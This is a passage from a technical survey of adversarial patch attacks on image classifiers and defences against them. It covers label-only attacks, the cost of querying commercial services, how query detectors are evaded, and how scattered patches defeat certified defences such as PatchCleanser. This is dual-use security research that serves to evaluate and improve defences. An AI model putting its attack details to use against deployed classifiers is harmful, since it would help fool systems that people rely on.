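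These scores cover only the patch. Measured over the whole image, the visible patch on ResNet-50 also has a fairly high similarity of 0.82, because the other 86% of the image is unchanged. Ji and colleagues report SSIM for the whole image, and by that measure the visible patch of Brown and colleagues (0.959) is less noticeable than their own ring (0.929). The visible patch covered only 3.5% of the image, so its high score is weak evidence that a person would miss it. Ji and colleagues plan to test their patches on people.

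A faint printed patch would still cover only part of the scene, but it would lose several other advantages that make patches deployable, such as strong colours and the ability to work on an unknown image. To be invisible, an opaque sticker on a wooden table has to reproduce the grain and shadows underneath it as they appear from one camera position, so the attacker has to know the scene in detail. The adversarial part changes that background only slightly, so errors in the printed colours could hide it and also make the sticker's edges visible.

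Ji and colleagues' ring avoids some of these problems because the edge of a traffic sign has a simple, standard colour that is easy to match in advance. The same approach would be much harder on a cluttered table.

The physical test in *IAP* starts from an ordinary sticker image instead of the background, so it doesn't settle whether faint patches work in print. During the search, the attack placed the patch at random among four positions so that it would not depend on one exact spot. The printed patches caused some misclassification in 70% of cases, across five kinds of object with five photos each. (Twenty-five photos can't give exactly 70%, so this figure is probably rounded.) The result is encouraging for visible stickers, but the digital success rates above 99% were measured on a different kind of patch.

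### Could the patches of LOAP, PatchAttack and Patch-RS work in print?

Anyone can print the patches that these three attacks produce, but the experiments on the three methods do not show whether printed patches would still fool a classifier. Rao and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Croce and colleagues all describe digital tests, and the later comparisons in the CamoPatch and STROKE papers are also digital.

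The papers cite other attacks to support their claims about physical use. Rao and colleagues cite the traffic-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues and a patch that attacks object detectors. Croce and colleagues cite two attacks on object detectors and one that puts stickers on a camera. These works show that some printed attacks succeed, but those attacks were designed for physical use.

An attacker would have to place an image-specific patch very precisely. If a 224 × 224 photo shows a scene 2 m wide, each pixel covers about 9 mm. Since a one-pixel shift can disable a finished LaVAN patch, a sticker less than a centimetre out of place might fail. Changes in the light or background could also disrupt the patch, so it would be most likely to work with a fixed camera and an unchanging scene.

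The three attacks would probably not suffer equally from printing.

- **LOAP** tunes every pixel separately, which makes fine, fragile patterns likely. But its gradients make it easy to combine with expectation over transformation, with blur and colour errors among the simulated changes.
- **Patch-RS** uses eight extreme colours, all of which fall outside the limits that Ji and colleagues set for printing (32 to 223). A camera may not resolve its late single-pixel changes, but the large squares from early in the search should survive better.
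- **TPA** looks like the best candidate, because its repeating textures should tolerate small placement errors. However, it often needs several stickers, and it still chooses them for one particular image.

These are predictions from how the attacks work, and a printed test could easily overturn them.

The universal version of Patch-RS is closer to what a physical attacker needs, but it would also have to average over changes in size, angle and colour to prepare a patch for printing. Testing ten simulated prints for each training image would increase the queries per candidate from 30 to 300, so the same query budget would cover a tenth as many candidates.

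The attacker could instead skip the simulation and search with a real camera. If a screen showed one candidate per second, 10,000 queries would take just under three hours, though a patch on a screen has different colours from a printed one. Printing and placing a new sticker every minute would take almost seven days, so a low query count would be valuable. TPA's average of 983 queries on ResNet50, with up to eight patches, would take about 16 hours at one query per minute.

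Camera noise would also make random search less reliable. In a real scene, the loss varies even between two photos of the same patch. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 0.05, and a typical useful change lowers the loss by 0.02. Patch-RS would then often keep useless changes and reject useful ones because of the noise. Averaging several photos of each candidate would reduce these errors but use more queries. With 25 photos, for example, the standard deviation would fall to 0.01.

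## Attacks on remote services: label-only access, query limits and detection

An attacker can query a classifier freely when it runs on their own computer. But many classifiers run on someone else's server, and the owner decides whether to return a full list of scores, a few rounded scores or just a label for each image. The owner can also charge for each image, limit the rate of requests and watch for suspicious ones.

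### What each attack loses

LOAP needs gradients, so it can't run against a remote service that returns only labels or scores. TPA, Patch-RS and the black-box adaptation of LOAP need fairly precise scores. Suppose a change to the patch lowers the true class's probability from 0.998 to 0.996. A service that rounds to two decimals returns 1.00 both times, so Patch-RS discards a useful change and TPA's untargeted reward, ln(1 − y), is undefined. A service that lists only its top five classes also makes targeted attacks harder, because the attacker sees no score for a target class such as "lionfish" until it enters the list.

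Owners can also distort the scores on purpose, with mixed results. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Luo and Guo, 2026) found that attackers who adapt their tactics can bypass even the best existing defence of this type that an owner can simply add to a model.

When a service returns only the label, score-based attacks lose the signal they rely on. Chen and colleagues tested such attacks in this setting by giving them artificial scores made from the label, with about 0.9 for the top class and the remaining 0.1 spread evenly over all classes. Every patch that fails then has the same loss. Patch-RS, as published, keeps a change only if the loss falls, so it stays at its random starting patch and tests thousands of variations on it. TPA's agent receives the same reward for every failure, so it has nothing to learn from and its choices of texture and position stay close to random.

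### DevoPatch: shrinking a patch that already works

DevoPatch, the label-only attack of Chen and colleagues, avoids this problem by starting from success. It takes its patch from a second photo, which the classifier already assigns to the target class. (For an untargeted attack, any wrong class will do.) The patch is a rectangle that shows the same region of that second photo, so four whole numbers describe it completely: the row and column of two opposite corners. The search is a form of differential evolution:

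1. Draw ten large rectangles at random and keep only ones that already produce the wrong label.
2. Take the smallest rectangle and add the difference between the coordinates of two others.
3. Shift each of the four coordinates by −1, 0 or 1 at random, and query the classifier.
4. If the new rectangle still produces the wrong label and is smaller than the largest of the ten, put it in that one's place.
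5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the queries run out, and return the smallest rectangle.

Suppose the smallest rectangle runs from (40, 50) to (180, 170), with an area of 140 × 120 = 16,800 pixels. Two others run from (45, 60) to (190, 180) and from (38, 62) to (195, 176). Subtracting the corners of the last rectangle from those of the one before it gives (7, −2) and (−5, 4). Adding these differences to the corners of the smallest rectangle gives a new one from (47, 48) to (175, 174), before the random shifts. It covers 16,128 pixels, and one query is enough to check whether it still works.

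The attacker learns from the label only whether a rectangle works. Gradual improvement can be measured by the rectangle's area, which the attacker can compute without a query.

The steps shrink as the ten rectangles become more alike, and most of the progress comes in about the first 1,000 queries. Multiplying the differences in step 2 by four keeps the search going longer. On ResNet-152, this reduced the average area of untargeted patches from 10.00% to 6.91% of the image, but increased the number of queries needed to reach the smallest patch from 1,350 to 7,083.

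Chen and colleagues compared the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, giving them access only to the classifier's predicted labels. They allowed up to 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 50,000 for targeted ones. They fixed the patch area for TPA and Patch-RS slightly above DevoPatch's average.

| Labels only | ResNet-152: success | Area | Mean queries | ViT-B/16: success | Area | Mean queries |
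|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted: coloured rectangles | 99.5% | 14.10% | 10,000 | 98.2% | 14.32% | 10,000 |
| Untargeted: TPA | 84.8% | 10.05% | 2,768 | 82.3% | 14.06% | 3,109 |
| Untargeted: Patch-RS | 55.4% | 10.05% | 4,754 | 42.1% | 14.06% | 6,152 |
| Untargeted: DevoPatch | 100% | 10.00% | 1,350 | 100% | 13.84% | 1,314 |
| Targeted: TPA | 82.0% | 24.12% | 12,614 | 71.8% | 26.36% | 23,795 |
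| Targeted: Patch-RS | 0.1% | 24.12% | 49,950 | 0.2% | 26.36% | 49,940 |
| Targeted: DevoPatch | 100% | 23.78% | 1,262 | 100% | 25.99% | 1,257 |

Patch-RS is much less effective without the classifier's scores. With them, it fooled a ResNet on 79.5% of images using a patch that covered 0.8% of the image. With labels alone, it succeeds on 55.4% using a patch more than twelve times as large, although the network is also deeper. TPA's success rate falls much less, which supports the earlier finding that its textures matter more than its learning.

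DevoPatch's 100% success rate follows almost directly from its design, since it starts with patches that work and always keeps the last successful one. Patch area is the more informative result, but the comparison gives DevoPatch an advantage. Its 10.00% is an average, so a patch covering 30% of a difficult image can still count as a success, while TPA and Patch-RS were limited to 10.05% on every image.

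It is also debatable whether the targeted patches fool the classifier. A quarter of the picture comes from a photo of the target class, often with part of the target object in it. If someone pastes the front half of a lionfish over a photo of a cat, "lionfish" is arguably a reasonable answer. For untargeted attacks, much of the effect seems to come from covering the object. When Chen and colleagues replaced the second photo with a plain colour, the attack still succeeded on practically every image, with average patch areas of 13.5% to 15.3%.

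In untargeted attacks, the vision transformer needed a patch about 40% larger than ResNet-152 did. Mixer-B, which uses neither convolutions nor attention, needed 14.76%. Chen and colleagues conclude that these two designs are more robust, but they tested only one network of each kind.

### HARDBEAT: universal patches from labels

DevoPatch has to start again for every image. *Hard-label Black-box Universal Adversarial Patch Attack* (Tao, An and colleagues, 2023) introduced HARDBEAT, which builds universal patches from labels alone. Testing each patch on many images helps make up for the missing scores, because the attacker can count how many images it fools. If one patch makes the classifier label 12 of 100 frogs as birds and a variation raises that to 15, the variation is better. Each such test takes 100 queries, so a budget of 50,000 queries allows only 500 tests.

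HARDBEAT first searches for a good patch position, then keeps it fixed while it optimizes the patch's content. It adds small random noise to the patch, records which versions produce the target label, and uses this to estimate how to change the pixels. It gives more weight to images on which the patch has recently made progress. It also sometimes returns to one of its four best earlier patches, or to a blend of two good ones. On one CIFAR-10 network, HARDBEAT produced seven patches with success rates above 90%, compared with three without the blending and two without the weighting.

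Each patch targets one ordered pair of classes, for example by making the network classify frogs as birds. Ten classes give 90 such pairs, and the 43 classes of GTSRB give 1,806. The patches measured 7 × 7 pixels and covered 4.79% of the image. Tao and colleagues allowed 50,000 queries per pair, or 25,000 on GTSRB, and tested two networks on each of four datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers, and STL-10, which contains ten classes of objects and animals. The table counts the pairs for which the patch exceeded a given success rate on the test images. HopSkipJump is a label-only pixel-level attack that Tao and colleagues adapted to patches.

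| Dataset and network | Pairs | HARDBEAT: above 90% | HARDBEAT: above 50% | HopSkipJump: above 90% | HopSkipJump: above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 90 | 7 | 25 | 0 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 90 | 12 | 26 | 0 | 9 |
| SVHN, ResNet18 | 90 | 4 | 34 | 0 | 9 |
| SVHN, ResNet34 | 90 | 3 | 33 | 0 | 12 |
| STL-10, GoogLeNet | 90 | 12 | 35 | 4 | 12 |
| STL-10, DenseNet121 | 90 | 3 | 21 | 0 | 6 |
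| GTSRB, MobileNet-V2 | 1,806 | 70 | 293 | 28 | 103 |
| GTSRB, ResNet50 | 1,806 | 156 | 428 | 74 | 157 |

HARDBEAT is clearly the better attack, but it fails on most pairs. It found a patch that worked on more than 90% of the images for only 3% to 13% of pairs, and one that worked on more than half the images for only 16% to 39%. Tao and colleagues argue that any weak pair is a vulnerability someone can exploit. This is true for an attacker who can choose among pairs, but one who needs a stop sign to be classified as one particular other sign would probably fail.

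A version of Sparse-RS adapted to use only labels exceeded 50% on nine pairs for the CIFAR-10 ResNet18 and on four for the SVHN ResNet18. Random search can make some progress with labels alone because it can compare candidates by the number of images they fool.

### What "commercial service" meant in the HARDBEAT test

Tao and colleagues also attacked classifiers on two commercial platforms, Microsoft Azure and Clarifai. They uploaded SVHN to both and had each platform train a private classifier for the ten digits. The classifiers had accuracies of 94.8% and 89.0%, and the team queried them through the platforms' ordinary prediction interfaces.

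With ten attack images and 240 queries per patch, HARDBEAT reached an average success rate of 74% on both Azure and Clarifai. HopSkipJump reached 60% on Azure and 53% on Clarifai. Each average covers ten class pairs, with 100 test images per pair.

In this test, HARDBEAT worked through a real commercial interface on a model whose weights and design the attacker couldn't see. The result doesn't establish that it can fool the companies' general image-recognition products, which handle far more classes and more varied images. Tao and colleagues also knew the full list of classes and had photos from the same dataset.

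The choice of pairs probably raised the averages. All 20 patches had success rates above 50% after 240 queries, whereas on the local SVHN networks only about a third of the pairs reached that level after 50,000 queries. On Clarifai, seven of the ten pairs had 4 as the target digit and the other three had 3. A random draw from the 90 possible pairs would hardly ever produce that, so 74% is probably the result for favourable pairs.

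### What queries cost in time and money

Image-classification services are cheap. In an example on Oracle's price page, classifying a million images costs $250, or $0.25 per 1,000. Google Cloud prices each type of analysis per 1,000 images, with the first 1,000 free each month, and the software directory GetApp lists Google Cloud's starting price as $1.50. The table applies both rates to untargeted Patch-RS with a 20 × 20 patch on ResNet, ignoring free allowances. The last two columns assume that the service lets the attacker classify ten images per second and one image per second, respectively.

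| Patch-RS on ResNet | Queries | At $0.25 per 1,000 | At $1.50 per 1,000 | Ten per second | One per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 438 | $0.11 | $0.66 | 44 seconds | 7 minutes |
| Mean | 2,808 | $0.70 | $4.21 | 5 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Failed run | 10,000 | $2.50 | $15.00 | 17 minutes | 2 hours 47 minutes |

The median greatly understates how many queries the attack needs on average, because it would stay at 438 even if every image in the slower half took the full 10,000. Attacking 100 images would take 43,800 queries at the median, but the mean of 2,808 implies 280,800, more than six times as many. Failures account for most of the difference. About 20.5% of the attacks fail after 10,000 queries each, which contributes 2,050 queries to the mean, so nearly three quarters of all queries are spent on failed attacks. The attack uses about 3,530 queries per success (2,808/0.795).

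An attacker with many suitable images can use fewer queries per success by abandoning each attack after 438 queries, the point by which half of the attacks succeed. Each success would then take at most 876 queries on average, or $0.22 at the lower rate. The median is therefore a fair guide only for an attacker who doesn't need a particular image to work.

Even attacks that need many queries are affordable. A HARDBEAT patch with 50,000 queries would cost $12.50 at the lower rate and $75 at the higher one. The universal version of Patch-RS, with 3 million queries, would cost $750 or $4,500. At one query per second it would also take almost five weeks, so a strict rate limit is a bigger obstacle than the fee. Local tests don't show this delay because their queries run much faster. Chen and colleagues ran 10,000 queries on each of 1,000 images in 6.33 hours on one graphics processor, or about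 440 queries per second.

### Detecting a sequence of queries

A service can also detect an attack from the similarity of its queries. Two Patch-RS candidates for the same photo differ in at most 800 of 50,176 pixels, even if the patch has moved. Ordinary customers rarely send thousands of images that are 98% identical. Detectors called stateful defences therefore store recent queries and flag any new image that is too similar to an earlier one. One of them, Blacklight, compares short digital fingerprints of many small segments of each image, which is faster than comparing whole images.

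The detection threshold is hard to set because legitimate users can also send nearly identical images, as a shop does when it uploads frames from a fixed camera. If a service receives a million images a day and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it raises 1,000 false alarms daily. *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* describes the trade-off between catching attacks and sparing innocent users as fundamental, and notes that developers usually choose thresholds that work well in practice, with little understanding of the formal limits.

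Universal attacks are harder to spot because they spread their queries over several photos. Tao and colleagues ran an adapted version of HARDBEAT on the Clarifai model and checked the queries with the detector Blacklight. It flagged 0.2% of the queries on average, and none for seven of the ten pairs. The patches reached an average success rate of 70%. A service that blocked the account at the first alarm would have interrupted three of the ten attacks, all after query 160 of 240.

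In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026) examined several detectors of this kind and found weaknesses, some shared and others specific to individual systems. A patch attack tailored to the detectors substantially lowered detection rates and raised success rates, which is strong evidence against the 100% robustness that some developers of such detectors had claimed. However, the attack's final images are pixel-level adversarial examples with only small, bounded changes, so the study doesn't measure how often the detectors would catch Patch-RS or DevoPatch.

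Ali and colleagues also tested a defence that randomly crops and resizes each image before classification. It cut the success rate by up to 26.5 percentage points. Because the same image gets slightly different scores each time, the attacker can't tell whether the patch or the crop changed the score. Adding random noise to the input works on the same principle, but *Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks* describes the robustness of a widely used version as limited.

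Random cropping might work better against image-specific patches, because it shifts the patch by a few pixels and a one-pixel shift was enough to disable a finished LaVAN patch. It should be less effective against universal patches that the attacker has optimised for random positions.

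## Tests against defended classifiers

Nearly all the success rates so far come from classifiers with no defence against patches. A defender can train the classifier to handle patched images, or process each image to neutralise any patch. Tests of these defences are easy to get wrong, because almost any defence looks good against an attack that was not designed to overcome it.

### Adversarial patch training

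In each batch of 100 training images, Rao and colleagues leave half clean and add a LOAP patch, made against the network's current weights, to the other half. Training looks for the weights w that solve

min_w { E[max_{m,δ} L(f(x'; w), y)] + E[L(f(x; w), y)] }

Here L is the cross-entropy loss, x the clean image and x' the patched one. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the position m and content δ that raise the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which lowers the loss on patched and clean images together. The network can't memorise the patches, because the attack makes new ones as the weights change. On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and 200 passes through them, training takes about 5 million patches, so each gets only 25 iterations and no restarts.

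The table gives error rates in % for models trained with different kinds of patches. The attack is LOAP with full location optimisation, and an image counts as misclassified if any of the 33 runs succeeds.

| Patches used in training | CIFAR-10: no attack | CIFAR-10: under LOAP | GTSRB: no attack | GTSRB: under LOAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 | 100.0 | 2.7 | 98.8 |
| Fixed position | 10.1 | 85.1 | 2.1 | 93.9 |
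| Random position | 9.1 | 63.3 | 2.1 | 16.4 |
| Random location optimisation | 8.7 | 62.8 | 2.4 | 10.4 |
| Full location optimisation | 8.8 | 45.1 | 2.7 | 10.6 |

The model in the last row makes no more errors on clean images than the normally trained one. This is unusual, since training on pixel-level attacks often lowers clean accuracy. Rao and colleagues suspect that patched images are different enough from clean ones for the network to learn both without conflict.

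The defence works well on traffic signs, where an error of 10.6% corresponds to a success rate of about 8%, compared with about 99% against the normal model. On CIFAR-10, LOAP still succeeds on about 40% of the images that the model classifies correctly without an attack. Training with the patch always in the same corner hardly helps on traffic signs. The error is 93.9%, compared with 79.9% after training with random noise patches.

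### How much the result depends on the attack

With 50 iterations and three restarts, LOAP raises the best CIFAR-10 model's error to only 24.4%, compared with 45.1% under the full attack. Under the weaker test, the model trained on randomly placed patches looks equally robust, with an error of 25.7%, but the full attack separates the two models by 18 points.

Even the full attack may have underestimated the true error. Rao and colleagues ran the random-position attack for increasing numbers of iterations on the model trained on random positions. The model's error was 18.1% after 100 iterations, 37.9% after 500 and 57.2% after 1,000, with no sign of levelling off. They point out that an attacker needs far more computation against a patch-trained model, but this is a weak obstacle for anyone with a copy of the network.

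The position search makes each training patch take more computation, so Rao and colleagues also compared models with the number of forward passes fixed at 50 per patch. The errors are again percentages, measured under LOAP with full location optimisation.

| Patches used in training | Iterations per patch | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed position | 50 | 76.9 | 91.6 |
| Random position | 50 | 35.7 | 20.0 |
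| Random location optimisation | 25 | 62.8 | 10.4 |
| Full location optimisation | 10 | 56.5 | 23.2 |

On CIFAR-10, training on randomly placed patches gives an error of 35.7%, compared with 45.1% for the headline model. The headline model also used more forward passes, at 125 per patch. However, the random-position patches take 50 backward passes each, while those with full location optimisation take only 10. If a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, the random-position model still needs less compute than the headline model (150 units against 175). For CIFAR-10, optimising each patch's content seems to have mattered more than searching for its position. On traffic signs, the low-compute random search for a position gives the best result.

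Universal patches have almost no effect on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with full location optimisation. This training reduced the classifier's robust test error against them from 74.8% to 9.1%, close to its error without any attack. The test covered only one target class and one patch position.

All of these tests used 8 × 8 patches placed outside the centre of the image, as in training. They don't show how robust the models are to patches that cover the object, or to patches found by a different kind of search.

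### TPA against defences built for other attacks

Yang and colleagues ran TPA, which places pieces of texture from a library, against two networks that seemed promising as defences. The first uses feature denoising, which smooths the network's internal features while training it on pixel-level attacks. The second was trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which objects keep their shapes but have random textures. The researchers expected the second to be the best available defence because it should rely little on texture.

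| Network | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under TPA | Average area | Average queries | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 72.8% | 0.3% | 5.06% | 1,137 | 99.7% |
| Feature denoising, ResNet152 | 61.6% | 1.6% | 4.71% | 919 | 94.6% |
| Shape-trained network | 73.7% | 0.5% | 5.19% | 1,242 | 100.0% |

(These figures are for patches of 4% each. The paper's text puts the shape-trained network's accuracy at 77.7%, but its table gives 73.7%.)

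Feature denoising protects against the attacks it was built for. After 100 iterations of projected gradient descent, a standard white-box attack that changes the whole image slightly, the network still had an accuracy of 45.5%. TPA reduced accuracy to 1.6% without access to the weights. This doesn't make TPA a stronger attack in general, because it can change pixels by any amount. The network was trained to ignore small changes across the whole image, but not a large change in one place.

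The denoising network was even easier to fool with plain colours. Yang and colleagues' coloured rectangles reduced its accuracy to 0.0% while covering an average of 0.48% of the image, less than a tenth of the area they needed on the ordinary ResNet50. Targeted attacks needed more area and more queries, and succeeded slightly less often.

Shape training made practically no difference. This may be because a piece of texture also contains edges and small shapes, so a network that relies on shape can still respond to it. The network may also still rely on texture more than its training suggests, since it is as accurate on ordinary photos as one without shape training.

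The third defence, Local Gradients Smoothing, is designed to counter patch attacks. It finds regions where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as they tend to in an adversarial patch, and smooths them before the image reaches the classifier. It lowered TPA's targeted success rate on ResNet50 only from 99.7% to 97.5%, though the attack had to cover 13.25% of the image instead of 9.97%.

He, Ma and colleagues, in *DorPatch*, a paper from the 2024 security conference NDSS, report the opposite for LOAP. With a patch covering 3% of an ImageNet photo, LOAP reduced a network's accuracy to 4.7%, and smoothing restored it to 99.9%. (That is higher than the 96.0% they give for smoothed images without a patch, so the exact figures are a little suspect.)

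He and colleagues made the LOAP patches against the bare network and added the smoothing afterwards, whereas TPA attacked the smoothed classifier itself. TPA's agent earned no reward for textures that the smoothing destroyed, so it moved on to others. This lets TPA adapt to a defence even if the attacker does not know there is one. A LOAP attacker has to build the defence into the gradient calculation, which He and colleagues note is how earlier work bypassed the smoothing. The TPA result is therefore the better guide to how well the smoothing protects the classifier.

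### PatchGuard: limiting what a patch can reach

A certified defence can prove, for certain images, that no patch up to a given size will change its answer, whatever the patch's content and position. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the defence classifies correctly and for which it has such a proof. Accuracy can't fall below that share under any permitted attack, including a future one with full knowledge of the defence.

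In most convolutional networks, each internal feature depends on a large part of the image, so a small patch can disturb nearly all the features. The defence in *PatchGuard* (2020) uses networks in which each feature depends only on a small window of the image, called its receptive field.

Suppose each window measures 17 × 17 pixels and neighbouring windows are 8 pixels apart. A 224 × 224 image then has 26 × 26 = 676 windows, and a 32 × 32 patch touches at most 6 × 6 = 36 of them. To outweigh the other 640, the patch has to produce unusually large values in those 36. PatchGuard masks such values before adding up the evidence. The attacker therefore has to keep the values small enough to avoid masking, which leaves the patch with little effect on the result.

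However, small windows make it harder to recognise whole objects. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *CertMask* that restricting the receptive field can lower accuracy on clean images. This restriction also rules out standard networks such as ResNet.

### PatchCleanser: two rounds of masking

*PatchCleanser* (2021) presents a defence that works with any classifier because it changes only the image. The defence uses a set of masks (36 by default) chosen so that at least one covers the patch completely, wherever it is.

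1. Cover the image with each mask in turn and classify all 36 versions. If the answers agree, return that answer.
2. If they don't, take each version whose answer differs from the majority and add every other mask to it, one at a time.
3. If all of those doubly masked versions give the same answer as before, return it. If no version passes this test, return the majority answer.

Suppose a patch on a photo of a cat makes the classifier label it "dog", and only mask 14 covers the patch. The first round gives 35 predictions of "dog" and one of "cat". In the second round, PatchCleanser keeps mask 14 in place and adds each of the others in turn. The patch stays hidden, so every prediction is "cat", and PatchCleanser returns that label.

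Now suppose mask 20 produced "fox" because it left part of the patch visible. When the defence adds mask 14, it covers the rest of the patch and the answer changes to "cat", so "fox" fails the test.

This reasoning works whenever the classifier recognises the clean image under every pair of masks. A defender with labelled photos can check that condition. With 36 masks, the check takes 666 forward passes: 630 for the pairs and 36 for the single masks. If every prediction is correct, no patch of the permitted size can change the result.

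*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser reaches a clean accuracy of 83.9% on ImageNet and a certified accuracy of 62.1% against one square patch covering 2% of the pixels. Patch-RS, the random-search attack, uses a 20 × 20 patch that covers only 0.8%, so these figures imply that it could succeed on at most (83.9 − 62.1)/83.9 = 26% of the images that the defended classifier gets right. Its success rate on the unprotected ResNet of Croce and colleagues was 79.5%.

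The certified accuracy is much lower than the clean accuracy because the masks have to be large. A 2% patch is about 32 pixels wide and has 193 possible positions along each side of a 224 × 224 image. If six masks per side have to cover all these positions, each mask must be 64 pixels wide and hides 8% of the image. Two masks together can hide 16%, and the classifier has to recognise the object with every pair of masks applied.

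### Recent figures for certified defences

On traffic signs, the guarantee depends heavily on this tolerance for masks. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applies PatchCleanser to GTSRB with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. The original defence certified 1.7% of the images with one network and 4.8% with another. Training the networks with masks raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, but lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 points.

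The same study attacked the networks with actual patches. Without a defence, the normally trained networks kept accuracies of 76.1% and 76.6%. The original PatchCleanser lowered these to 72.8% and 74.6%, because the networks misclassified the masked signs. With mask-aware training, the defended networks reached 80.9% and 85.7%. The patches targeted the undefended networks, so an attacker who took the masks into account might do better, but couldn't reduce accuracy below the certified share.

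After LOAP-based training, accuracy was 89.4% on the same type of signs with a larger patch of 6.25%. However, no proof guarantees this accuracy, and the patch had to stay out of the centre, whereas the certificate also covers patches over the middle of the sign.

Lyu and colleagues designed CertMask to reduce the computation that masking requires. It uses a single round in which exactly k masks cover each possible patch. If the predictions differ and one class appears exactly k times, CertMask returns that class. Because there is only one round, the number of forward passes grows with the number of masks rather than with its square. They report up to 13.4 points more certified accuracy than PatchCleanser, with clean accuracy almost unchanged. This is the largest gain across several datasets and patch sizes, so it can't simply be added to the 62.1% above.

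The rule as stated also seems exploitable. An attacker may influence every answer for which no mask fully covers the patch, and could try to make a wrong class also appear exactly k times. The guarantee holds only if something rules this case out.

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness. PatchCleanser's certificate assumes a clean image, but a deployed system can't tell whether the images it receives are clean. If a patch has changed the answer from "cat" to "dog", the mask that covers the patch restores "cat", so the answers under different masks can't all agree. PatchCleanser may still return the right label, but it can't confirm that the label is safe.

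MRCert applies up to four masks to determine whether an image contains no patch, one patch or more, and can issue a certificate in the first two cases. Its certified accuracy for images that already carry an adversarial patch is 35.1% on ImageNet, with a patch 16 pixels wide (0.5% of a 224 × 224 image). The figure is lower because the classifier has to classify the clean image correctly under every combination of four masks. With 36 masks, there would be 58,905 such combinations.

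### One patch of known size

PatchCleanser, CertMask and MRCert all assume that the attacker uses one connected patch and that the defender knows its maximum size. MRCert can recognise some images with two patches but doesn't certify them. The table compares the attacks against a guarantee for one square patch covering 2% of the image.

| Attack | What it places | Within the guarantee? |
|---|---|---|
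| Patch-RS, untargeted | One square, 0.8% | Yes |
| Patch-RS, targeted | One square, 3.2% | Right shape, too large |
| Patch-RS, universal | One square, 5.0% | Right shape, too large |
| LOAP on 32 × 32 images | One square, 6.25% | Right shape, too large |
| TPA | One to ten squares of 2% to 10% each | Only with a single 2% patch |
| STROKE | At least 21 thin strokes at the 2% setting, unless it succeeds sooner | No |

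A defender can handle larger patches by using larger masks, but fewer images can then be certified. Defending against several patches is much harder. For two, PatchCleanser has to try every pair of masks in the first round and every pair of those pairs in the second. He and colleagues calculate that this takes about 198,000 forward passes per image, and that three patches would take 25.5 million. For TPA's maximum of eight untargeted patches, the first round alone would take about 30 million passes, and eight masks, each covering 8% of the image, could hide almost two thirds of it.

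### DorPatch: pieces that survive the masks

Scattering a patch isn't enough to defeat PatchCleanser, because masking some of the pieces may stop the rest from working. DorPatch, an attack by He and colleagues, spreads its pieces widely and optimises them to keep working when some are hidden. It uses the classifier's gradients but needs no knowledge of the defence.

The table shows ImageNet results for a patch that covers 3% of the image, when PatchCleanser protects against patches of the same total area. The last column is the share of images for which PatchCleanser certified a wrong answer. The stickers come from Eykholt and colleagues.

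| Attack | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, PatchCleanser | Wrong answer certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOAP, one square | 4.7% | 89.5% | 0.0% |
| Scattered stickers | 0.0% | 56.4% | 0.8% |
| DorPatch | 4.4% | 10.2% | 49.8% |

With 12% of the image covered, DorPatch reduced accuracy to 1.0%, and PatchCleanser certified the wrong answer in 87.1% of cases. PatchCleanser's proof covers only connected patches, so this result doesn't contradict it. But a user who sees the certificate can't tell that the image breaks this assumption, so the certificate can be worse than none. Trying two masks at a time helped very little, raising accuracy from 10.2% to 16.3% in the first round of masking (the second would have taken too long).

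LOAP did badly even where the guarantee doesn't apply. When its patch covered 12% of the image and the masks were designed for patches covering 3%, accuracy was still 77.4%. A partly covered LOAP patch apparently loses most of its effect. However, He and colleagues ran LOAP at its default settings against the undefended network, and an attacker who optimised a large patch against the masks would probably do better.

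DorPatch also worked when printed. He et al. attached the pieces to two printed photos of street signs, covering 12% of each, and filmed them from 0.4 and 0.7 m at angles of up to 30 degrees. Accuracy with PatchCleanser was at most 2.4%. Preparing the pieces took about 30 minutes, compared with five for a single square patch.

The attack's main weakness is that it needs access to the model. Patches made on DenseNet121 that covered 6% of the image fooled ResNet50 in only 45.3% of cases. He et al. argue that every certified defence that assumes the patch is connected is vulnerable to such attacks. This is plausible, but their tests of certified defences focus on PatchCleanser.

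### STROKE on robust networks

The STROKE attack places thin coloured rectangles by random search and needs only the classifier's output scores. *STROKE* reports tests on three defended networks, with up to 10,000 queries at the 2% area setting. Two are ResNet-50 networks trained against pixel-level attacks, with different limits on the size of the pixel changes.

| Network | Success rate | Mean queries |
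|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 98.4% | 796 |
| Trained against pixel-level attacks, limit on total change | 100.0% | 381 |
| Trained against pixel-level attacks, limit per value | 100.0% | 243 |
| BagNet17 with PatchGuard | 55.2% | 4,817 |

As with Yang and colleagues' coloured rectangles, networks trained against faint noise were easier to fool than an ordinary one.

Such training did help against DorPatch. On CIFAR-10, with 3% of the image covered, a network trained against pixel-level attacks kept 57.3% accuracy, compared with 0.6% for a normally trained one. With 12% covered, its accuracy fell to 13.0%. The training may have helped here because DorPatch, unlike STROKE and the coloured rectangles, limits how conspicuous its changes are, which makes them more like the noise in the training images.

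PatchGuard is the only defence in the table that clearly hindered STROKE, although it was designed for a single patch rather than scattered strokes. In the example with 17 × 17 windows, a horizontal stroke of 24 × 2 pixels touches up to 15 windows. Twenty-one strokes could touch up to 315 of the 676 windows, while a single square of about the same total area touches 36. Since the strokes can reach far more features than one patch, it is a little surprising that PatchGuard still withstood 44.8% of the attacks.

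### Pairings without a test

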